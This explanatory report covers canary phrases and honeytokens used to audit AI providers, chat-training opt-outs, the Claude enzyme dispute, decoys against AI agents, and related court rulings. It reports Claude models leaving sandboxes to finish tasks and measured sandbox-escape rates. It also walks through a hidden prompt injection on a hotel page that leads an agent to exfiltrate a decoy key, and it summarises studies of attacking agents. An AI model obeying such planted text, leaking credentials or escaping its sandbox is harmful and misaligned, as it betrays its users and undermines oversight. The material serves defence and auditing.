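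The calculation also assumes that each prompt leaks independently of the others, which is false if thefts happen in a few short windows. Suppose an attacker copies everything a provider receives during one two-hour window in a five-month period (about 3,600 hours). An auditor who sends all 3,000 decoys in one randomly chosen hour has roughly a one in 1,200 chance of overlapping with the theft. An auditor who sends one decoy every 72 minutes throughout the five months is certain to have at least one stolen. The rule of three gives both auditors the same limit, but only the second has tested the provider throughout the period.

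Even a well-timed decoy reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. If thieves try one stolen key in ten, the theft rate could be as high as 1% even when the alarm rate is below 0.1%. If they try none, the test can't put an upper bound on the theft rate. It also can't show how many prompts a provider stores in breach of its promise, because a stored prompt triggers no alarm until someone acts on its contents.

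Large collections of stored prompts can also leak. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 302.ai, an intermediary for AI services, had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents. A honeytoken in one of those chats would have alerted its owner only if someone had found it among the files and tried it.

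## Can users find out whether their chats were used for training?

The companies behind most consumer chatbots say they may train on users' conversations, but users can't see whether a company trained on a particular chat or whether it obeyed a request not to. Canaries could help answer both questions, but one person who plants a single secret phrase in a chat is very unlikely to learn anything.

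### What the companies say

Jennifer King and her team at Stanford compared 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, 2025). They found that all six companies trained on chats by default, and that some gave users no way to opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely, and only some said they removed personal details before training.

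*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and settings of five chatbots. The table shows the results for consumer accounts in February 2026. Companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees.

| Chatbot | Training on chats by default | Limits or costs of opting out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | If the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation anyway |
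| Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turning the setting off also stops Google from saving chats for the user to return to |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Anthropic may still use chats that its safety software flags to improve its safety models |
| Grok | Yes | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has the same effect as in ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it, but the default is unclear | Policy mentions an opt-out without clearly explaining how to use it |

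ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok also offer temporary or private chats, which the companies say they don't use for training. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days otherwise, but the longer period doesn't apply to conversations the user deletes.

An opt-out has limits even when the company respects it. It applies to future training, so it can't remove what an existing model has already learned. It also may not cover everything that companies call "improvement". Christakis points out that the word can mean training a chatbot on the text of chats, adjusting how it answers, building software that detects abuse, or studying how people use the product. A canary mainly helps detect the first. An abuse detector trained on a chat might flag similar messages, but it could never write out the canary.

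Asking the chatbot doesn't help much. Christakis asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas from a chat could leak to other users. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek advised him to assume other people might read anything he typed. Christakis didn't treat these answers as evidence of what the companies do, because chatbots often make things up, including about their makers' practices.

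### The people who read chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. A contractor reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal information from the chats, but acknowledges that it misses some. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

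Cox saw internal documents and real prompts, which are much better evidence of human review than a user could get from a decoy. A honeytoken link in a chat might show that a reader opened it, but a contractor can usually rate an answer without opening any links.

This kind of review may also leave little of a user's own wording in the model, because the ratings teach it which answers people prefer, and it can learn that without memorizing the user's message. The contractors can also read only a small sample of chats. If 500 of them each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 250,000 a week, or about one for every 3,600 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. OpenAI may train on many other chats that no contractor reads.

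### Why one secret is not enough

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her boat is called Velvet Anvil Thursday Spoon. If a new model can't give the boat's name when she asks a year later, the company may still have trained on her chat.

The company might have selected her chat for training but removed the boat's name as a personal detail. It might have kept the name but trained the model on the chat only once, among billions of others. In Google's Smart Compose experiment, the canaries with the fewest copies left no measurable trace. The company might also have trained the model to predict only the chatbot's replies, with her message as context, so that training would not have pushed the model to learn the name.

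To see how these obstacles combine, suppose the company trains on 10% of the chats it is allowed to use, its filter leaves half of the canaries intact, and the finished model can recall a fifth of those. The chance that a given canary is detectable is then

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01

These rates are invented, and the last is probably generous. Even so, a user with one canary would find nothing 99 times in 100. With n independent canaries,

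chance of at least one detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 canaries this is 63%, and for 300 it is 95%. If the chance per canary were 0.1%, reaching 95% would need about 3,000 canaries, by the rule of three.

The canaries need to come from many unrelated accounts. If all 300 secrets are in one person's chats, and the company samples whole accounts rather than individual chats and chooses one in ten, it will miss all of them nine times out of ten.

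The auditor also has to avoid false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1% per canary, 300 canaries that the company never used would produce three detections on average. A long random secret makes chance matches very unlikely. If software draws four words at random from a list of 1,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. If an auditor then asked for each of 300 phrases 1,000 times, the chance of even one lucky match would be about one in 3 million. A filter for personal information is also less likely to flag ordinary words than a phone number or email address.

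### A test that could work

A consumer group could recruit 2,000 volunteers who already use the same chatbot. The company might recognize newly created accounts as a group and exclude them, although they would be easier to organize. For each volunteer, software would draw a random phrase and choose, with equal odds, whether to turn the training setting on or off. It would also generate nine held-out phrases for each volunteer, 18,000 in all, that nobody sends to the chatbot.

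Each phrase needs a cue, such as an invented person who owns a boat with that name. Volunteers would work the cue and the phrase into ordinary conversations, perhaps several times over a few weeks. They would avoid the feedback buttons, because clicking one could give the company permission to train on a chat in the opted-out group.

Volunteers could also get the chatbot to include the phrase in its reply, in case the model learns only from replies. But if they just ask it to repeat the phrase, the model may learn to copy the phrase instead of memorizing it, as in OpenAI's experiments with four-digit codes. Some volunteers could leave a stronger trace by writing the phrase in a simple code and asking the chatbot to decode it, though this would make their chats look less natural.

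Before testing, the auditor would deposit the phrases, the coin-toss results and a plan with a third party. The plan would specify the questions, the number of attempts, what counts as a match and which future models to test. Otherwise an auditor who found nothing could keep trying new models and accepting looser matches until they found a match.

The auditor then has to wait for a model trained after the volunteers' chats. A model's published knowledge cutoff is only a rough guide, because it may describe the web pages in the main training run, and the company could add chats later. Testing several successive models would help. The auditor would give each model only the cue, with web search turned off, from accounts that had never held any of the phrases.

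If each opted-in canary has a 1% chance of being detectable, 1,000 opted-in volunteers should produce about ten detections. The table shows how to interpret the possible results, assuming no held-out phrases turn up.

| Training on | Training off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several detections | None | The company trained on chats and mostly or always respected the opt-out |
| Several detections | Several detections | Some chats reached the model despite the opt-out |
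| None | None | The company didn't use the chats, or the test was too weak to detect it |

If a held-out phrase does turn up, something is wrong with the test. The auditor's list may have leaked, for example.

The opted-in group shows whether the test works. If a company openly trains on opted-in chats and the auditor can't find any trace of them, then finding no trace of opted-out chats doesn't show whether the opt-out works.

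Testing whether an opt-out works takes more volunteers than detecting training. With 300 people in each group, the auditor would expect three detections among those who allowed training. If the setting made no difference, all three would fall in that group by luck one time in eight. With 1,000 people in each group, the auditor would expect ten detections, and the chance of all ten falling in that group by luck would be about one in 1,000. The larger audit could still miss a partial failure. If the company mistakenly treated 10% of the opted-out chats as opted in, the 1,000 opted-out volunteers would produce one detection on average, and the auditor would see none 37% of the time.

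A multiple-choice version could detect fainter traces. The auditor gives the model a cue and ten phrases in random order, one planted and nine held out, and asks which belongs with the cue. A model that never trained on the chats will choose the planted phrase 10% of the time. This is a small rank test, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. If training raised the success rate to 13%, the auditor would expect 130 correct answers from 1,000 opted-in volunteers instead of 100. Chance alone would produce 130 or more correct answers less than once in 500 such tests. But the questions reveal the phrases to the company, so the auditor should save this version for last and use each phrase only once.

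A developer could run an audit with far fewer volunteers, because it knows which chats it used and can compute the model's probabilities. Outside auditors need so many volunteers mainly because they have neither advantage.

### Answers that look like training

Many chatbots have a memory feature that saves facts from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. If the user with the boat uses her usual account to ask a new model for the boat's name, the model may answer correctly on the day it is released without having been trained on her chat. Turning memory off helps, but asking from a different person's account is safer.

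A shared link can cause a more confusing false alarm. Some chat services let users publish a conversation at a web address. If a crawler finds the page, a chatbot may fetch it while answering, or the company may train on it as part of a collection of web pages. In the second case, the model was trained on the canary, but the company may not have used its private chat records. A volunteer who posts about the experiment on social media creates the same problem.

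Random assignment partly protects against this. Volunteers in the two groups should be about equally likely to share a link, so leaks through public pages should produce similar numbers of detections in both. A large difference between the groups is still good evidence that the training setting mattered. A few detections in the opted-out group are harder to interpret. The auditor would have to check those volunteers' accounts for shared links, feedback clicks and chats that the company's safety software might have flagged.

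### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026, a group of biologists suspected that a company had learned from their chats, but had planted no canaries. Anthropic had announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known type of enzyme, a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

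Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had not published this work but had shared parts of it with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays an interview with The New York Times in which Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. He has since decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

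Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The statement about training goes further than Anthropic's consumer policy, which has allowed training on chats by default since September 2025. The statement and the policy are compatible if Anthropic had permission to use chats but didn't train the model that ran the search on them. An outsider would need the company's training records to check this.

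Before September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only when users submitted feedback. If the team discussed the repeats with Claude before then, or had opted out, Anthropic's policy would not normally have allowed it to train on those chats.

By October, Mestre had a different explanation. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description suggested. He told CNN that the two groups' results were "essentially the same finding", but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't show that it had.

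The resemblance between the findings can't show whether Claude learned from the Copenhagen chats, because the repeats exist in nature and anyone who searches the right DNA carefully enough can find them. Other scientists also knew about related systems. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic said that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, though not its combination with the repeats and the partner gene. Claude could have found the pattern in the data, learned something relevant from published papers, followed hints in its instructions or learned from the chats, and the finding might look the same in each case.

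The team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", comes closer to a canary. If a model from before the dispute used that name with web search turned off, that would be some evidence that the name was in its training data. The evidence would be weaker than for a random phrase, because a team member might have used the nickname in a talk, or someone else could have made the same pun. The team first found the enzymes in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. Newspapers have now published the nickname, so it can't be used to test later models.

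If the researchers had put random phrases in their drafts, they might have been able to show that Anthropic trained on the drafts. That still wouldn't show that Claude used the drafts to find the enzyme system, since a model can memorize a phrase from a document without relying on the document's ideas. Anthropic could investigate this by rerunning the search several times with a model that it finished training before the team shared its findings. If the older model also picked out the repeats, Claude probably didn't need the team's chats. If the older model missed them, it might just be less capable.

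## What do honeytokens reveal about AI agents that can reach private data?

A chatbot mostly works with the text its user types or pastes in, but an AI agent can also fetch information itself. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as tools for opening files or requesting web pages, and writes a command for one of them. The program runs the command, adds the result to the model's prompt and asks for the next command, until the task is finished.

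An agent often sees more than its task requires. People tend to give it a whole folder, mailbox or account because nobody knows in advance which files it will need, and it may have to open many others to find them. Programmers also keep passwords and access keys in configuration files beside their code, so an agent fixing a bug may read those too. All of this text goes into the same prompt, where a key can end up next to a stranger's web page. A honeytoken among the files can help show whether an agent came across a secret it didn't need, and what happened to that secret afterwards.

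### Reading, passing on and using

An agent can read a decoy, pass it on or use it. These are separate events, and each appears in a different log.

| Event | Best record | Limits of other records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the decoy | The agent software's record of the text it gave the model | A file log shows only that some program opened the file |
| The agent passed it on | The record of the agent's messages and tool commands | A network log may show where data went but not what it contained, because most traffic is encrypted |
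| Someone used it | The log of the service the decoy belongs to | The agent's own records can't show what a stranger did with the key later |

An agent's program can open a decoy file without the model reading the key inside. Suppose the program searches 400 files for the word "invoice" and returns only the matching lines. If the line with the key doesn't contain that word, the file log will show that the program opened the decoy, but the model never received the key.

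Many decoys raise an alarm only at the last stage, when an intruder uses them. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes Canarytokens, a free service whose decoys include a web address for an intruder to fetch, a hostname to look up and a cloud key to try.

An owner who keeps more than one log can learn more. The decoy servers that hrbrmstr helps run recorded which machine took each key. On September 3, 2026, an alert showed someone trying one of those keys from a machine that had never contacted the servers. The alert alone couldn't have shown how that machine got the key.

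### A decoy key and a hidden instruction

Suppose Ana asks an agent to compare three hotels for the dates in her travel folder. The folder also contains a file called "backup settings" with a decoy key to an empty cloud account. One hotel's web page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to look for access keys and include any they find in a request to another website.

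This is a prompt injection, and it can work because the model receives Ana's request and the hotel's page as one stream of text. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, so developers may never fully solve the problem.

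If Ana's agent obeys the paragraph, it might leave this trace:

- At 10:02:05, the agent's records show that it fetched the hotel's page, including the hidden paragraph.
- At 10:02:11, it opened "backup settings", and the key appeared in the text given to the model.
- At 10:02:16, it requested a page on an unfamiliar website, with the key at the end of the web address.
- At 2:40 that afternoon, the cloud provider logged an attempt to use the key from another country and alerted Ana.

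The third entry shows that the key leaked, even if nobody ever tries to use it. The first two suggest that the hidden instruction caused the leak, because the agent opened the file six seconds after fetching that instruction and had no reason to open it for a hotel comparison.

From the afternoon alert alone, Ana would know that the key had leaked but not how. When the agent read the file, its software also sent the key to the company that runs the model, and the Dragos study showed that prompts can leak from such companies. If the attempt to use the key had come from Ana's own computer, the agent itself might have made it.

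To get firmer evidence about the cause, a tester could run the task 200 times with the hidden paragraph and 200 times without it, using a new decoy key each time. If the agent sent out 30 keys in the first group and none in the second, the paragraph would almost certainly be responsible. If it sent out about 30 in each, the tester should look for another cause, such as the agent's standing instructions.

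### How many leaks decoys catch

In their June study, *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) measured how well decoys detect this kind of attack. They placed decoy credentials in models' prompts and tried injected instructions from four public collections. Their main tests used open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. One detector searched each answer for the decoys. Before the model wrote anything, a second examined its internal calculations for signs that it was about to reveal a credential. A third kept a running score of how much a conversation had given away. They measured false alarms on 1,000 ordinary prompts, some of which asked the model to use tools for legitimate reasons.

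| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the answer | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Decoy search and incoming filter | 82% | 15% |
| Full system, without access to the model's internals | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full system, with access | 94% | 1.8% |

The decoy search caught only 30% of attacks, but it was a useful addition to the filter. Together they caught 82%, and at least 22 percentage points of that were attacks the filter had missed.

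The full system caught far more attacks than the decoy search, but most of its alarms could be false if attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were attacks, it would catch 94 and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be wrong. The decoy search would catch only 30 attacks, but it would raise few enough alarms for a person to investigate each one. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 prompts, so by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, though it should be much lower if the decoy is a long random key.

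In a separate, smaller test, the decoy search recognized a leaked decoy 99% of the time. Most of the missed attacks were therefore probably ones in which no recognizable decoy appeared in the answer. Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for an agent that leaks one of the keys it can see, chosen at random:

chance of detection = decoys ÷ (real keys + decoys) × (1 − miss rate)

If an agent leaks one key at random from a set of one real key and four decoys, the chance of detecting the leak is about 79%, given a 1% miss rate. The researchers call random choice a modeling assumption, "not a security theorem". It doesn't apply when the agent has a reason to pick a particular key, such as injected instructions to get the payroll password.

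Decoys did worst when the model leaked a secret gradually. In 50 conversations of 20 turns each, they detected only 6% of such leaks, while the running score detected 90%. This comparison is preliminary because the researchers made up the conversations and tested only 50.

The study also doesn't cover cases like Ana's, in which the agent sent the key inside a tool command. The researchers tested only for secrets in the model's written answers. They call this omission a "severe structural blind spot" because many real agents use credentials mainly through tools. They recommend checking each command for decoys before the software runs it. Until someone measures how well that works, the 30% and 94% figures are a poor guide to agents that can browse the web or send email.

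### Agents that are trying to break in

Decoys may work better against an agent that an attacker has sent to explore a network, because the agent has to look around. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) designed honeytokens to expose attacking agents and combined them with methods that mislead or delay the agents. They describe 15 techniques in all and report that the techniques protected all 11 practice machines they tested, which came from hacking exercises. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, and the models behind such agents have become much more capable since.

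*ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes a November 2026 test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Tracebit gave attacking agents limited access to a replica of a company's Amazon cloud account, where it had planted nine decoys. The agents used a version of ARTEX, the attack tool that the thieves in the Dragos study used. They touched at least one decoy in each of the 59 runs.

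| Model running the agents | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached a goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

An early, specific alert is valuable because attacking agents produce so much activity. Tracebit cites an intrusion investigated by Google in which an ARTEX agent generated 240 log events. Someone would have had to pick those out from the system's other activity while the attack continued. But an alert may not leave much time to respond. In the one successful run with GPT-5.6 Cyber, the agents reached their goal after 12 minutes 22 seconds.

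The agents reached a goal in 58 of 60 runs without traps and 11 of 59 runs with them. The traps also contained misleading text, including a fake security report that labeled genuinely vulnerable systems as decoys, so this difference doesn't show that alarms stop attacks.

Taken alone, 59 detections in 59 runs would put the miss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, but only for this replica, these traps and agents told to break in. Every run was an attack, so the test can't show how often an honest agent would set off the same alarms. Tracebit (2026) cautions that the results of its similar tests in October describe one cloud environment and exclude runs in which a model refused or something broke.

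Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) covers agents that leave their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In a replay of recorded tests with deliberately weak setups, decoys would have interrupted about 93% of those exits.

### Making decoys believable

A decoy needs to look like something its owner would keep. PHANTOM, the system Weinberg presented in May 2026, fills in a decoy with an organization's own details, such as the names of its services, databases and teams. Weinberg generated 32 decoys this way, covering eight types of credential and four sample organizations, and compared them with 32 made from generic templates. On a believability scale from 0 to 1, PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the generic ones 0.576. The two groups scored almost equally on correct formatting. The largest measured gap was in how well the decoys fitted the organization,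 where PHANTOM's scored 0.705 and the generic ones 0.396.

Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people judged the decoys. A program counted a decoy as accepted if its believability score was at least 0.65. That cutoff lies between the two groups' averages, so it turned a moderate difference into an almost total one. The program also gave decoys credit for containing the organization's names, which PHANTOM inserts by design. Weinberg simulated the study's three security scanners as well, and they flagged 13% of PHANTOM's decoys and 39% of the generic ones. The results show that PHANTOM's decoys score well under these rules, but not that a thief or an AI agent would mistake them for real credentials. Weinberg suggests a larger study with security professionals.

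If PHANTOM's decoys are convincing, they may also cause more false alarms. An agent with a legitimate task on a company's real test database has a good reason to try a decoy that looks like the password for it.

### Why touching a decoy doesn't show intent

In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that any interaction with a honeytoken "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity". That rule is reasonable for a fake administrator password that no employee should try, but much less reliable for a file on a drive that an agent searches.

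An agent can trigger a decoy while doing legitimate work. One of CISA's examples, reported in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026), is a fake spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive. If a manager asks an agent to collect the latest project figures, the agent should open that file. CISA also says a good tripwire should be distinct from normal behavior, detectable with the organization's existing monitoring and tied to a clear response. By that standard, opening a file is a poor tripwire for an agent that routinely searches whole folders, while sending a key to an unfamiliar website is a good one.

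Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks, and hidden instructions hijack ten of them. If agents open a decoy in 2% of normal tasks because they search widely, and in nine of the ten hijacked tasks, the company will record about 2,000 harmless reads and nine harmful ones. If agents send the decoy's key to an outside website in six hijacked tasks and, by mistake, in one normal task, six of those seven alarms are real. These figures are invented, but a company could measure how often its agents open decoys or send keys without an attack by running them on ordinary tasks with decoys in place.

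Even a real alarm doesn't show who or what was responsible. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that different causes, including tampering with a model or its software, lead to the same observable behavior, an agent accessing resources that nobody directed it to use. Anthropic distinguishes misuse by a careless or malicious user from harmful actions that a model takes without being asked. It has also seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a task. An investigator has to read the agent's instructions and the text it received before the event to tell these causes apart. The user may have asked the agent to look for exposed passwords, in which case the agent should find the decoy and report it to the user.

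An agent's actions after crossing a boundary are often more informative than the crossing itself. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases but, once outside, misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

### When a decoy stays quiet

A decoy records nothing unless the agent opens it, so what it can reveal depends on where its owner put it. If a folder contains 200 files, one of them a decoy, an agent that opens five at random has a 2.5% chance of opening the decoy. With ten decoys among the 200 files, the chance of opening at least one is about 23%. If the agent reads the user's email instead, the decoys in the folder will record nothing.

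More decoys improve coverage, but they also need maintenance and make it more likely that an honest agent will come across one by accident. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, hasn't seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys, and suggests adding them to projects that already have a security team's attention, including those involving AI agents.

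A decoy that raises no alarm is also poor evidence that an agent behaved well in the places it did visit. The agent might read a real password from the file next to the decoy and paste it into an email without triggering the decoy. To rule this out, the owner also has to search the agent's records for the real passwords. This search needs care, because any log of everything the agent read will contain those passwords too.

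## What can regulators and courts conclude from these audits?

An audit can help a privacy regulator decide whether a model contains personal data, help a court decide whether a company copied a book or song, or help a consumer agency decide whether a company broke a promise to its users. Each question needs different evidence, and outside tests can usually provide only part of it.

| Legal question | What a test can contribute | What company records can add |
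|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain personal data? | Real people's details that the model produces with web search off, or planted secrets with high exposure | How the company filtered its data, and the results of its own attacks on the model |
| Did the company copy a work? | A long near-verbatim passage, or a rank test on a planted marker | Which copy the company used and how it got it |
| Was a privacy promise false? | A marker that surfaces from data the company promised not to keep or train on | Storage logs, deletion records and lists of training files |

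Whether a provider broke its promise depends on the exact terms. Even if a marker shows that the provider stored a prompt, the terms may let it keep suspicious requests for abuse checks.

Regulators can also find a broken promise without a marker. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. The commission alleged that Everalbum had kept them. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

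### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data but not anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, whether a finished model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that some models do, but that regulators have to decide case by case.

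A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or get such data by querying it, even by accident. The board requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for every person in the data. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the cost, the time and the technology available. They must also consider attackers with direct access to the model, so a filter that blocks private details in a chat app isn't enough. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

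Testing a sample of people cannot easily show that the risk is insignificant for everyone. Suppose a company tries to extract the records of 3,000 randomly chosen people and fails every time. By the rule of three, it can say with 95% confidence that the attack would succeed for fewer than about 0.1% of people. If the training data covers 10 million people, the attack could still succeed for up to about 10,000 of them.

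The board lists attacks a company might test its model against, including membership inference, making the model repeat its training data, and reconstructing records from its parameters. It adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. This caution matters most for membership inference, which does little better than guessing on the main training data of large language models. The board expects tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

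Companies also have to document what they did to protect people, who tested the model and how, and what the testers found. If a regulator can't confirm from this that the measures were effective, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company therefore has the burden of proof, whereas an author who sues for copyright infringement normally has to prove copying. An inconclusive audit could defeat either the company's claim to a regulator or the author's claim in court.

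A company can benefit from a finding that its model is anonymous. If it trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, although it would still cover any personal data that users typed in. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, France's regulator, the CNIL, requires more than documents from a provider that wants to take its system outside the GDPR's scope. The provider must always include the results of re-identification attacks.

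### France's testing library

Many companies don't know how to run these attacks. Researchers have published hundreds of them, often with code that works only for the original experiment. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes an 18-month project to build a common set of tools, which the CNIL and three partners began in June 2025. The partners are France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit that studies digital platforms, and a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

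In its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), CNIL invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the tools without pay. The application form had them state whether they could provide only a model's answers or also internal values, such as its error on each example, and whether they could supply "shadow models", the reference models that the strongest membership tests need. A volunteer that could offer neither internal values nor shadow models would have had to rely on weaker attacks.

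The partners released the first version of PANAME on December 7, 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). It connects to a model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and writes a report. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* adds that it works with online services and downloaded models, and that about 30 companies tried it before release. The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out leaks.

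The project's main result so far is the software. The partners don't appear to have published what the volunteers found in their own models, so it's too early to say how many models would pass or how well the tools detect real leaks. Planted canaries would help measure detection, but many companies will run the tools on models that someone else has already trained.

### Two rulings on what a model contains

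In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether a model can itself be a copy of its training data.

In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that it had trained the model on some of Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim that the model's output copied its photographs. That left the argument that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

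On November 4, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, but found that the model's parameters neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. Training on a photograph had changed the parameters, but that did not make them a copy of it. Getty did win a narrow trademark claim because early versions of the model had generated images with Getty's watermarks. Getty had not added the watermarks to detect training, but they worked much like canaries, since a model is unlikely to produce a company's logo unless it has trained on pictures with that logo. The watermarks could not show that the model had stored any particular photograph.

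A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of nine songs' lyrics, mostly word for word, when asked simple questions. OpenAI argued that its models don't store individual texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court compared the answers with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, reports that the judges were convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law.

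CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court held both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers to be unlawful. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, provide information and pay damages. However, Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that it dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The two courts had different facts, and each may have been right about the model before it. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so a model trains on them many times, while most stock photographs have far fewer copies. GEMA also had long matching passages, while the English judge no longer had to decide whether any output copied a photograph. A future claimant in England who extracted a nearly identical photograph from a model's parameters would have evidence that Getty's case lacked. The Getty ruling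 doesn't settle whether that evidence would be legally sufficient.

The Munich court's reasoning also limits what a data watermark can prove. A test that combines small differences across 1,000 documents may show beyond reasonable doubt that a company trained on them, even if the model can't reproduce a sentence from any of them. Such a result would be good evidence that the company copied the documents during training, but poor evidence that the finished model contains them.

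Lawyers disagree about the Munich ruling. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook training for copying. An early commentary, TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, calls some of the reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. OpenAI appealed, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that the appeal was still open. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges had also pointed to C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice that could clarify the law for all member states. In England, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

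### What company records have settled

Researchers extracted long passages of *Harry Potter* from a Claude model, but the passages couldn't show where Anthropic got the book. In a US lawsuit, the parties can investigate that kind of question through discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant records.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors obtained records showing that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. They didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their work, so tests of its answers would have added little to their case. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

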